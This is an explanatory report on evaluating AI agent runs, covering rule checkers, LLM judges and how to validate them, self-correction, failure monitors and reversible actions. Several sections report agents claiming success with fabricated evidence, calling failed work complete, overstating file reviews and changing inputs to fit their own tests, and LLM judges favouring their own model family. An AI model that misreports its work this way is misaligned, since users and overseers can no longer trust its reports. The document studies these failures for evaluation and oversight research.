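A strict rule will also flag legitimate exceptions unless its author includes them. If a manager can waive the identity check, the rule should forbid a refund until the agent has verified the customer or received a waiver, and the log must record the waiver. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, an LLM judge flagged 18 cases in which an agent turned on roaming for a phone. The checker correctly allowed them because its data showed the phone was abroad.

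Who can grant an exception also matters. AgentLTL's "block and warn" setting lets an agent override a block by repeating the call. This may be reasonable for a rule against duplicate lookups, but it would defeat the purpose of an identity check.

Frequent deviations may mean the rule needs to change. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) notes that conformance checking can reveal good practices that a process's designers had not thought of. If many agents open the order before verifying identity and no harm follows, the company could allow both orders. This reasoning is much weaker for refunds issued before verification, because the harm may be rare but expensive.

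Some rules are too vague to turn into code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of "do not share sensitive data", where the meaning of "sensitive" depends on the context. Hong and colleagues found the same difficulty with rules about tone, invented information and common sense, even in fairly precise policies.

Replacing a vague rule with a precise one changes what the rule covers. The tau2-bench airline policy tells agents not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a version that code can enforce. It blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This would prevent an agent from compensating a customer who wrote "I'd like my money back for the delay". It also wouldn't stop the agent from offering compensation in a message.

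*Sapien* (2026) uses rules that can specify the order of calls, compare data between them, and have a language model judge conditions written in plain language. For the refund agent, ordinary code could check that the customer's approval came before the payment, while the model would decide whether "fine, go ahead" counts as approval.

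## How far can a language model be trusted to judge a trace?

An LLM judge is most useful for questions that depend on what a text means. In the refund run, the agent ends by telling the customer that the refund is on its way. To check this statement, a judge has to compare it with the result of the status check in step 7. The message is true if the result was "accepted", but misleading if it was "awaiting a manager's approval", even though the amount is correct. Deciding whether the agent answered a question also requires a judge, while ordinary code can check amounts, times and the order of calls.

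The judge receives the trace and a set of written criteria. It usually has to return a score, a short explanation and pointers to the steps it relied on. *AgentLens*, a July 2026 benchmark by Explyt, which makes a coding agent, includes a prompt for this. (The study of "Lucky Passes" is a separate project with the same name.) The judge must list each distinct fault in a coding session, with its severity, frequency, cause and a short quotation from the log. A fault of low severity counts 1 point, medium 3 and high 7, and a repeated fault counts double. A judge might give the refund run 9 points, with 7 for paying before the identity check and 1 for each of the two needless lookups. It then writes a review of two to five sentences and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The prompt doesn't specify which score 9 points should lead to, so two judges could list the same faults and give different scores.

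The quotations are more valuable than the explanation because a reviewer can check them against the log. The explanation, like an agent's written reasoning, may not reflect what produced the verdict.

A program can also do part of the judge's work. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that does this for failed runs. A language model writes checks based on the descriptions of the agent's tools, any written policy and the run so far. In one example, a shop's agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. A check recounted the options in the tool's result and showed that the agent was wrong. The system lists every violation with its evidence, and an LLM judge uses the list to identify the decisive error, the one that made the run fail.

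### Rules that span many steps

Judges are less reliable when a rule connects events that are far apart. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compared LLM judges with a formal monitor on test runs in three simulated settings: delivering packages by truck, cooking a meal and taking a measurement with a thermometer. The rules included "package 3 should be delivered before package 2" and "after opening a door, go through it in the next step".

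The judges read the whole log and the rules in plain English. In the other method, a language model only labeled each step, for example by deciding whether the step delivered package 3, and a monitor applied the rules in temporal logic. This method had the highest F1 scores. Even a small model that labeled steps for the monitor did better than much larger models that judged the log without a monitor. Giving some judges the correct label for every step didn't reliably improve their scores, so their main difficulty was tracking the order of events rather than recognizing them.

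The monitor still depends on accurate labels. The language models labeled 98% to 99% of events correctly in the thermometer task and 87% to 99% in the kitchen, but only 77% to 79% in the truck task. The comparison also favors the monitor somewhat, because Alamdari and colleagues took the correct answers from the same monitor run on perfect labels. If a formula differed from the English rule, the test would have counted the mismatch as the judge's mistake.

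A second experiment used artificial traces made of unrelated events, such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The simple rule required one event to occur and another to follow at some later step. The complex rule allowed 16 sequences of events. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
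| Gap between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models got worse from a gap of about 10 and fell almost to guessing; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models also got worse |
| Number of rules, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models got clearly worse | The strongest models also got worse |
| Number of objects described in each step | Smaller models got worse; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models also got worse |

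Alamdari and colleagues also tried three wordings for seven rules: informal English, precise English, and precise English with the formula. None of them reliably improved accuracy.

The study included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have replaced, so the gap of 10 steps is probably out of date. But a monitor with correct labels makes no such mistakes at any distance, and it costs much less to run. For the refund agent, a language model would only need to label the conversation, since the other labels come from the tool calls.

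### AgentLens: five reviews of each coding session

*AgentLens* uses 16 coding tasks, such as fixing a bug or documenting a program. Explyt based them on interviews with programmers and on anonymized summaries of real use, but the sessions themselves are tests. Another language model plays the user, once as a relaxed person who rarely helps and once as an irritable one, which gives 32 sessions per agent. An LLM judge reviews each session on five dimensions:

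- End result: is the finished work complete and fit for purpose?
- Instruction compliance: did the agent follow the user's explicit rules and requested steps?
- Pitfalls: did the agent get stuck in loops, skip checks or declare success too early?
- Pleasantness: was it clear, accurate and helpful to work with?
- Tool calls: did it choose suitable tools and recover from their errors?

Alongside the judge, formal checks can run the project's tests, confirm that the agent changed only permitted files, or look for code errors. The overall quality index is the plain average of the five judged scores and the share of sessions that passed every formal check.

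Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest index, at 81.5 in Explyt's own agent and 76.2 in Claude Code, followed by GPT-5.5 in Explyt's agent at 73.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code passed the formal checks in the most sessions (91%), but its index was only 70.1 because the judge, GPT-5.4, gave it 62 for instruction compliance and 58 for tool calls. Explyt built the benchmark around its own product, which may give its agent an advantage.

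The written reviews sometimes explain a score that would otherwise be misleading. Kimi K2.6 came last with 28.1, which on its own would suggest a weak coding agent. However, 20 of 21 reviews of its tool calls described badly formatted requests, which *AgentLens* traces to a fault in the service through which Explyt accessed the model. Once the requests were formatted correctly, the agent usually used its tools successfully.

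A full run of the benchmark with Opus 4.7 can cost more than $100, or over $3 per session. Explyt runs the benchmark every night to catch faults in new versions of its agent.

The main gap is that Explyt had not completed a formal study of how well the judge agrees with human raters. Its staff compared some sessions informally, in trials they describe as small and preliminary, and had the impression that the judge agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another. The five scores are therefore better for finding sessions worth reading than for deciding which of two similar agents is better.

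### LiteTrajEval: one model call per run

Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, present a cheaper design from Huawei called LiteTrajEval. It makes one judge call per run and limits the trace to 50,000 characters:

1. In advance, a language model reads samples of past tool results and writes rules for marking a result as a warning or an error.
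2. For each new run, ordinary software applies these rules, shortens long results and replaces repeated text with a reference to its first appearance.
3. If the trace is still too long, the software trims the longest results. It starts with steps that look normal and keeps more of those marked as errors.
4. The judge reads what remains and returns the suspected steps, their causes and scores for progress, use of evidence, tool handling and recovery.

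The trimming could remove evidence that a judge needs. For example, when an agent gives a customer the wrong departure time, the correct time is in a tool result that looks normal. This matters less for short runs. The customer-service traces in the tests averaged about 36,000 characters, so most fitted within the limit, while traces of web and file tasks averaged about 83,000.

Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx on 73 failed runs from Barke and colleagues' collection. They used GPT-5-mini for both and ran AgentRx in its cheapest configuration.

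| | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| Web and file tasks: runs with a reported fault | 43 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Web and file tasks: human-labeled faults within three steps of a reported one | 45% | 83% |
| Retail tasks: runs with a reported fault | 25 of 29 | 26 of 29 |
| Retail tasks: human-labeled faults within three steps of a reported one | 59% | 82% |
| Cost for all 73 runs | $2.46 | $0.42 |
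| Time for all 73 runs | 4.4 hours | 31 minutes |

LiteTrajEval costs about 0.6 cents per run. With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the judge, the total cost fell to $0.11. Using only its rules for marking errors, without a judge, LiteTrajEval detected a fault in 57% of the failed web and file runs and 31% of the failed retail runs.

In one retail run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The shop's software can only cancel whole orders, and the agent cancelled everything. The human label for the failure was step 33. AgentRx selected step 11, where the agent had combined text with a tool call, the same minor fault that dominated the AgentPex results. LiteTrajEval listed steps 31, 33 and 35.

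The example also shows that the comparison isn't quite fair, because AgentRx names one decisive error per run, while LiteTrajEval can list several possible errors without penalty for extra guesses. The web and file runs had 78 labeled faults in 44 runs, so a tool that names one step per run would miss many of them even if it were always right. The retail runs had about one fault each, so they allow a fairer comparison. All 73 runs had failed, so the test can't measure a false-alarm rate, and a judge that reported a fault in every run would have had a perfect detection rate.

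Huawei also uses LiteTrajEval in a production trial, on an agent that investigates faults in a large cloud service. The agent makes hundreds of runs a day, each with several dozen steps, and small models on the company's own computers can judge all these runs within the normal budget. People who inspected some of the faults the judge reported found them plausible, but nobody has labeled the runs step by step, so the judge's accuracy in production is unknown.

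### Can judges find the faulty step?

General-purpose models still have difficulty finding the step where a long run went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents TRAVERSE, the most recent large test of this ability. People marked the first mistake, if there was one, in each of its 1,423 benchmark runs, and six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had to find it. The table gives the best result for each kind of task, which did not always come from the same model.

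| | Fixing code | Using a terminal | Analyzing biology data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the exact step | 26.8% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Came within three steps | 48.7% | 54.2% | 84.2% |
| F1 for whether the run contained a mistake | 69.9% | 88.2% | 80.0% |
| F1 if a judge flagged every run | 67.5% | 85.7% | 54.3% |

The biology runs were much shorter, which probably made mistakes easier to find, and only 38 of them contained one. Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failed run is easier than locating the mistake. The last row, calculated from the number of failed runs in each set, weakens this conclusion for the two coding sets, because half the code-fixing runs and three quarters of the terminal runs had failed. A judge that flagged every run as failed would have scored almost as high as the best model on those sets.

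Training a model to judge traces can help more than using a larger one. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on labeled coding and terminal runs, and report that it located mistakes better than much larger general models. Scout and Gemini 3.1 Pro also each chose the best of the same several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks. Of Scout's choices, 90.2% succeeded, compared with 84.3% of Gemini's.

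A judge's accuracy also depends on how it reads the trace. TRAIL, an older test, has 148 traces of research and coding tasks, in which people labeled 841 errors. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, gave GPT-5.4 each trace whole. Only 29% of the errors it reported in research tasks, and 7% in coding tasks, were in a span that people had labeled as faulty. When the same model judged one span at a time, with separate checks of the whole run, the figures rose to 82% and 86%. Nearly a quarter of the coding traces were too long for GPT-5.4 to read at once.

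The score ignores errors that the judge missed, so a judge could score well by reporting only the obvious ones. Madvil and colleagues also work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation software. The finding that judges do better on small pieces is still plausible, but something also needs to check the whole run. A judge given only step 5 of the refund run would find an ordinary $80 payment. It would also need step 6 to detect that the identity check came too late.

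Other tests measure different skills, so their scores can't be combined into one ranking:

- AgentRx's collection has 170 failed runs, each labeled with its decisive error. Barke and colleagues report that their tool located this step 75% more accurately, on average, than earlier methods.
- AgentRewardBench (2025) has 1,302 runs by web agents and tests whether judges agree with people about them. Its labels don't include detailed error types.
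- CodeTraceBench covers long coding runs. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a model that newer ones have since replaced, found faulty steps with an F1 of 16%, or 13% on the hardest runs.

The tests also define the right answer differently. In TRAVERSE it is the earliest wrong step, even if the agent later repaired the damage. Barke and colleagues look for the first error from which the agent never recovered. In one run they describe from an earlier dataset, the labeled error was a failed attempt to use a web browser. The agent recovered by switching to a file tool, and the run failed only later, when the agent invented a file path. A judge that named the browser error would match the earlier dataset's label but be wrong under Barke and colleagues' definition.

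### How to validate a judge

A company that wants to use a judge has to test it against human labels on a sample of the company's own traces. It needs to measure both precision, the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real violations that the judge flags.

The company needs both figures for each type of violation. Suppose a sample contains 90 messages in the wrong format and 10 skipped identity checks. A judge that catches every formatting error but misses every skipped check, the violation that matters most, still has an overall recall of 90%.

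A judge with high precision can still miss many violations. On the biology runs in TRAVERSE, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 22 runs and was right about all of them, a precision of 100%, but it missed 16 of the 38 runs that contained a mistake. A reviewer who read only the flagged runs would have found no errors in its judgments. Cao and colleagues' check of their judge had the same limitation.

Estimating how many violations a judge misses requires reading runs it did not flag, which is a lot of work when violations are rare. Suppose a judge flags 20 of 1,000 runs, all correctly, and a reviewer reads 100 of the other 980 at random and finds no violations. The true rate among the unflagged runs could still be about 3%, or 29 violations, which is more than the judge found. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run, so reading those 100 runs would take 33 to 40 hours. It takes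 less work to plant violations in copies of good traces, for example by moving the identity check to after the refund, and count how many the judge catches. As with other planted errors, this probably overstates recall.

Agreement between human raters limits how much the comparison can show. If two careful reviewers often disagree, no judge can agree closely with both. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

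kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each flag 5% of runs and agree on 95% of them, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.47, because they would agree on 90.5% by chance. In TRAVERSE, kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained it. Barke and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs, after their annotators had worked out shared definitions.

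Low agreement may mean that the labeling instructions are unclear. Madvil and colleagues found that TRAIL's annotators had labeled the same malformed tool call in two ways, sometimes blaming the model call that wrote it and sometimes the tool call that failed. Very detailed categories also lower agreement. When Rahman and colleagues had two language models sort mistakes, kappa was 0.66 for 10 broad families and 0.30 for 88 detailed categories, so the researchers based their conclusions on broader groupings.

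The company should also have the judge score the same trace several times. *AgentLens* reports that the quality index of one model, GLM-5.1, varied little over five runs, with a mean of 67.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9. But the agent repeated the tasks each time, so this figure combines the agent's variation with the judge's. Repeated scoring also won't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. If the judge compares two runs, the company should repeat the comparison with the runs in the opposite order. When Explyt did this for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus won on all five dimensions in both orders.

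Finally, a judge may favor models from its own family. Explyt had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same sessions, which came from agents running those two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the other agent. If the disagreements were random, these two figures should be about equal.

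The bias was strongest for pleasantness, where each judge favored its own family in 11 disagreements and the other family in none. Pitfalls had only one disagreement in which each judge favored its own family, perhaps because that comparison uses a fixed scoring scheme and treats small differences as ties. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the bias mattered mainly in close cases. A company that compares similar agents can use judges from two families and have a person read the sessions where the judges disagree.

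## Do agents notice and correct their own errors?

Agents correct many small slips within a few steps, but often miss the errors that make a run fail. The evidence comes from test runs, mostly by agents that write code or operate a computer.

Four measures describe recovery:

- Share of errors corrected: the number of errors the agent put right, divided by all its errors.
- Steps to correction: the number of steps from the error to the step that fixes it.
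- Share of error signals acted on: how often the agent changes course after a visible sign of trouble, such as an error message, a failed test or an unexpected result.
- Source of the correction: whether the agent found the error unprompted, reacted to a message from the software, or needed a user to point it out.

In the refund run, the agent corrected one of its two errors. It corrected the wrong order in one step but never recognized the early payment as an error.

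The agent acted on the only error signal it received, the details of the wrong order, so its rate was 100%. The payment tool accepted the early refund and returned no error. The agent made its one correction without prompting from the customer, who sent no message between steps 2 and 3.

### How many errors do agents correct?

The measured rate of self-correction depends on which errors researchers count and what they accept as a correction. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counted errors of every size, including clicks on the wrong field. It treated an error as corrected once the agent had fixed the immediate problem, even if the task later failed. Agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and 66 of 201 (32.8%) in a set of web tasks. A different model did the web tasks, so the lower rate may not be due to the websites.

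The corrections took a median of two steps in OSWorld and three in the web tasks, although the slowest took 78. In 172 of the 725 corrections, nothing in the trace showed that the agent had recognized an error. For example, an agent might switch between two product pages for several steps, then choose the right product without mentioning the delay.

Correcting only some errors did not help much. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they corrected every error, 18.0% where they corrected some, and 20.6% where they corrected none. A single uncorrected error can make a run fail, so the average share of errors corrected can overstate an agent's reliability.

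Rahman and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an agent recovers from its first mistake only if it goes on to solve the task. Agents recovered in 30.5% of runs with a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the first one. When they did notice it, they usually did so because of an error message. They caught it unprompted in only about one run in seven.

An agent can notice an error and still fail to recover from it, or recover without noticing it. In code-fixing tasks, agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks. In terminal tasks, where an agent types commands to a computer, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test can lead an agent to the right fix even if its reasoning never identifies the mistake. They describe these comparisons as directional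 because the samples were small.

Uncorrected errors also tend to lead to more errors. In the terminal tasks, 5.3% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 58.1% of steps after a wrong one. Hard tasks probably explain part of this gap, but the gap still contradicts the assumption that steps are independent, which the first section's 20-step calculation relies on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models runs in which errors can spread and agents can repair them. In that model, whether a long run survives depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers.

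In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) separately tested whether agents could notice, locate and repair errors. They collected 619 failed runs from six models working across several computer applications, and had people mark the error that caused each failure. They then restored the computer to its state at that error, or up to 25 steps later, and let the same model continue. The table combines the results for the three strongest models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3.

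| What the agent was told | Share of failed states it recovered from |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% |
| That it had made an error earlier | 24.3% |
| Which step and application the error was in, and its type | 36.8% |

Agents benefited more from learning where the error was than from learning only that one existed. Even with this information, they failed to repair most of the damage. GPT-5.5 completed 85.0% of the tasks from a clean start but, without help, recovered from only 21.7% of its own failed states.

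These rates are lower than those in *When to Intervene?* partly because every state came from a failed run, which leaves out errors that the agent fixed easily. Recovery also depended on the type of error. When the agents took over immediately after the error, 33 of their 48 unaided recoveries were from slips such as a misplaced click, and none were from planning errors. When they took over 25 steps after the error, none recovered unaided. By then, the screenshot showing the error had dropped out of the agent's memory, which held only the latest 20 screenshots.

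### When does a failed run go wrong?

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) traced how uncorrected errors develop. The study tested seven older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench. Each model used three scaffolds, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer. Of the 1,794 complete runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. Together they contained more than 63,000 steps.

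Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run. Two people then reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels, which include three points in time:

- The decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, determined that the run would fail. Its median position was step 7.
- Lock-in is the step after which the annotators observed no successful correction. Its median position was about step 12.
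- The first visible sign is the first output that reveals the failure. Its median position was about step 16, among the runs that had such a sign.

The annotators agreed closely on all three, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, but they had worked from the same drafts, which may have made agreement easier. The study and the terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues used both draw on the CodeTracer collection, so the two sets of findings are not fully independent.

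In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, the lock-in point, the agent was committed to building the site in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the version-control software returned a message that the folder was not a repository.

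The most common kind of decisive error, at 30.7%, was making an assumption without checking it. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In another 32.8%, it lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. Problems in the environment accounted for most of the rest.

#### Why the window for correction is only one step

The median step for the decisive error and the median step for lock-in are about five steps apart, but the median window between them within a run is one step. Both figures can be true because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. Five invented runs show how this happens.

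| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 2 | Step 14 | 12 steps |
| B | Step 4 | Step 5 | 1 step |
| C | Step 7 | Step 7 | 0 steps |
| D | Step 11 | Step 12 | 1 step |
| E | Step 15 | Step 16 | 1 step |
| Median | Step 7 | Step 12 | 1 step |

Run A has the earliest error and one of the latest lock-ins, so it moves the median lock-in later, but the length of its window hardly affects the median window. With averages, the window always equals the lock-in step minus the error step. Here the average lock-in is at step 10.8 and the average error at step 7.8, so the average window is 3 steps.

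The real windows varied just as widely. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, while in 20% the window was longer than ten steps. A company that planned for a typical window of five steps would act too late in more than half of the failures.

The same caution applies to the finding that visible signs appear around ten steps after the decisive error. Zhao and colleagues get this figure by comparing two medians, so the delay within a typical run could be quite different.

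### How do successful runs differ from failed ones?

In 71% of successful runs, the agent corrected at least one error before completing the task. The table compares successful and failed runs.

| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a visible error signal | 74% | 72% |
| Runs in which the agent acted on at least one signal before any lock-in | 92% | 37% |
| Median length of a recovery attempt | 5 steps | 12 steps |

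Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it. The first two rows support this, but the gap between 92% and 37% probably overstates the difference in attentiveness. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the first sign of an error often appears after lock-in. A successful run has no lock-in, so a response at any point counts. The figures also count runs with at least one response, so they don't show what share of signals agents acted on.

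A long recovery attempt is a useful warning sign. An agent that has spent 12 steps on the same repair may have misdiagnosed the problem. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents spend no longer on a recovery than a typical successful one takes. A strict limit of five steps could stop recoveries that would have succeeded, since about half of the successful ones took at least that long. Asking the agent to reconsider its diagnosis at that point would be less risky than stopping the run.

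### How much effort do agents waste after lock-in?

Only 18% of failed runs ended with the agent stopping soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted the runs by what the agent mainly did in its remaining steps, and counted all those steps as wasted.

| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
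| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Runs in which the agent repaired the wrong problem or repeated a failed approach accounted for 39% of the failed runs but 68% of the wasted steps. Repairs to the wrong problem are harder to find than repeated calls because each attempt may be new and sensible on its own. In one run, the agent received an error message saying that the "sudo" program, which runs commands with administrator rights, was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and spent its remaining steps building the requested shared folder in the wrong place.

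Like the hindsight measures of efficiency, this table includes effort that may have looked reasonable at the time. Even when a run can no longer succeed, a check that reveals the failure can stop the agent from telling the user that the work is finished.

### Can a monitor catch failures in time?

Stopping these runs early would require a monitor that detects lock-in while the agent is still working. Zhao and colleagues tested one by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the first part of a run and asking whether the run had passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 partial traces from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

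The monitor had 82% precision but at most 28.8% recall. Its median warning time before lock-in was zero, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before that point. Precision would probably be lower in production if fewer than half of runs fail, because there would be more successful runs to flag by mistake.

When the monitor was given the task's main requirements as well as its name, recall rose from 18.2% to 28.8%. For failures caused by an ignored requirement, it rose from 3% to 22%. A monitor can't detect that an agent ignored an instruction if that instruction isn't in the monitor's input, so a production log needs to include the user's full request.

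Other monitors have also given weak early warnings. Researchers often measure monitors by AUROC, the probability that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a monitor given half of each run had an AUROC of 0.680 on web research tasks, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own stated confidence.

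Higher scores can still be misleading if the monitor has only learned which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that labels every run of the second task as risky has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs without reading a trace, but it can't tell which attempts at either task will fail.

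When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts by the same model at the same task, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. They estimate that monitors need to score roughly 0.84 to 0.93 for stopping runs early to be worthwhile. Until monitors improve, a company would probably save more by deciding in advance which tasks to give an agent than by stopping runs that look unpromising.

### Does lock-in mean that recovery was impossible?

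A run that reached lock-in may still have been recoverable. Zhao and colleagues call such errors "empirically unrecoverable", meaning only that they did not observe a recovery. In the website example, nothing in the published account rules out moving the files into the repository after step 6. The annotators placed lock-in at that step because the agent never questioned its assumption.

A single run can't show what else might have happened. Suppose an agent would recover in 30 of 100 continuations from the same point. Someone who reads one of the other 70 will see no recovery and may conclude that recovery was already impossible.

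Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the chance of recovery by restarting agents from points inside failed coding runs:

1. The software repeats the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and checks that the results match.
2. At a chosen step, the agent takes over and continues with its remaining budget.
3. The software repeats this many times from the same step. The share of successful continuations estimates the agent's chance of success at that point.

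Here, a point of no return is the step from which the chance of recovery stays below 15%, with 95% confidence. This is much better evidence than reading one trace, but some runs may still recover after that step. The result also applies only to the agent tested, and a stronger model or a person might rescue the same run.

The measurements often disagreed with judgments based on reading the trace. Four LLM judges marked the first mistake in 47 failed runs by one agent. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the marked steps and found that the agent's chance of success did not fall at 64 of them. It also did not fall at 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human annotator had marked. The labels were for first mistakes rather than lock-in, so these results don't give an error rate for *Failure as a Process*. But they suggest that the step where an error looks decisive may not be where the agent lost its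 chance of success.

The difference matters to a company that wants to restart failing runs. In a simulation, restarting the task at the measured restart point raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge had marked lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

The method took an average of 331 continuations per failed run. Like the replay method for finding redundant steps, it needs an environment that software can reset, so it is impractical for most production traces.

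### How often do agents falsely report success?

In *Failure as a Process*, agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, for example by presenting fake evidence that the task was complete. The figure in the table of wasted effort is lower (15%) because it covers only runs where fabrication was the main behavior after lock-in. Fabrication began at or after lock-in in 84% of cases, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause.

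False reports remain common with newer models. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Each of the 69 tasks is a series of 5 to 15 requests, called steps, to build and extend the same software. A single step can involve hours of work and many tool calls. Hidden tests grade the result of every step.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 classify a sample of 2,157 final reports, without telling it which model had written them or whether the work had passed. For the requests that failed, the reports divided as follows:

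| Final report | Share of failed requests |
|---|---|
| Reported the work as complete, with no shortcomings | 52% |
| Named a specific problem and stopped anyway | 26% |
| Gave the time limit as the reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

Agents that named a problem had recognized that their work was unfinished, but they stopped without correcting the problem. They had a median of 66 minutes left.

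A report of completion is therefore weak evidence that the work is correct. When an agent reported no shortcomings, the work failed the tests 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all requests. The reports were more informative for some models than for others. Work that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as complete failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% of all its work. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%.

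The 52% and the earlier study's 26% aren't directly comparable, because the new tasks are much longer and a false report of completion doesn't require fabricated evidence. Many agents had tested their work, but only against their own understanding of the request. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test for a program that lays out web pages, but only 2 of those tests covered a feature that the agent had implemented incorrectly. The hidden tests included 22 for that feature.

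Other agents had evidence of the fault and dismissed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. The agent accepted the result because the earlier version of the code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two inputs to an email command to match its own test, even though this violated the written standard. Successful agents more often compared their work with an independent reference, such as the original program or an outside test suite.

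Some false reports are easier to detect because they contradict the agent's own trace. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files. They ran eight of the models on these test tasks in the command-line products that customers use. A file counted as read if the agent saw at least one line unique to that file.

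Agents asked to review a set of files left at least one unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the final report was misleading, either because it claimed the review was complete (52.8%) or because it did not mention the gap (27.5%). Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. A program can catch this kind of false report by comparing the files named in the request with those the agent opened, without judging the quality of the review.

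## Can the effects of an agent's actions be undone?

Software can undo many of an agent's actions, but only in systems the software controls and only while a copy of the earlier state exists. The evidence on rollback systems comes from tests, while the two incidents at the end of this section happened in production.

### The agent's memory and the state of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's working memory from the state of the world, both of which change as the agent works. Working memory is the conversation and tool results that the model reads before each step. Software can always cut it back by deleting the later text. Changes to the state of the world, such as files, bookings and bank balances, often can't be reversed this way. If software erased steps 5 to 8 from the refund agent's memory, the customer would still have the $80. The agent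 might even pay again, because its memory would have no record of the first refund.

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo | Reading a file |
| Reversible | An opposite action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it |
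| Compensable | No exact opposite exists, but a later action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Zhai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for actions that leave the world as it was.

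The idea of compensation comes from a 1987 database technique called the saga. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, describes SagaLLM, an agent system built on this technique. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance. If the work fails, it runs those actions in reverse order.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that an action may hurt people or waste their time before anyone compensates for it. The paper proposes a five-class scale, R0 to R4, for declaring how each tool's effects can be reversed. By default, the accompanying software asks for approval before any action in R2 or above.

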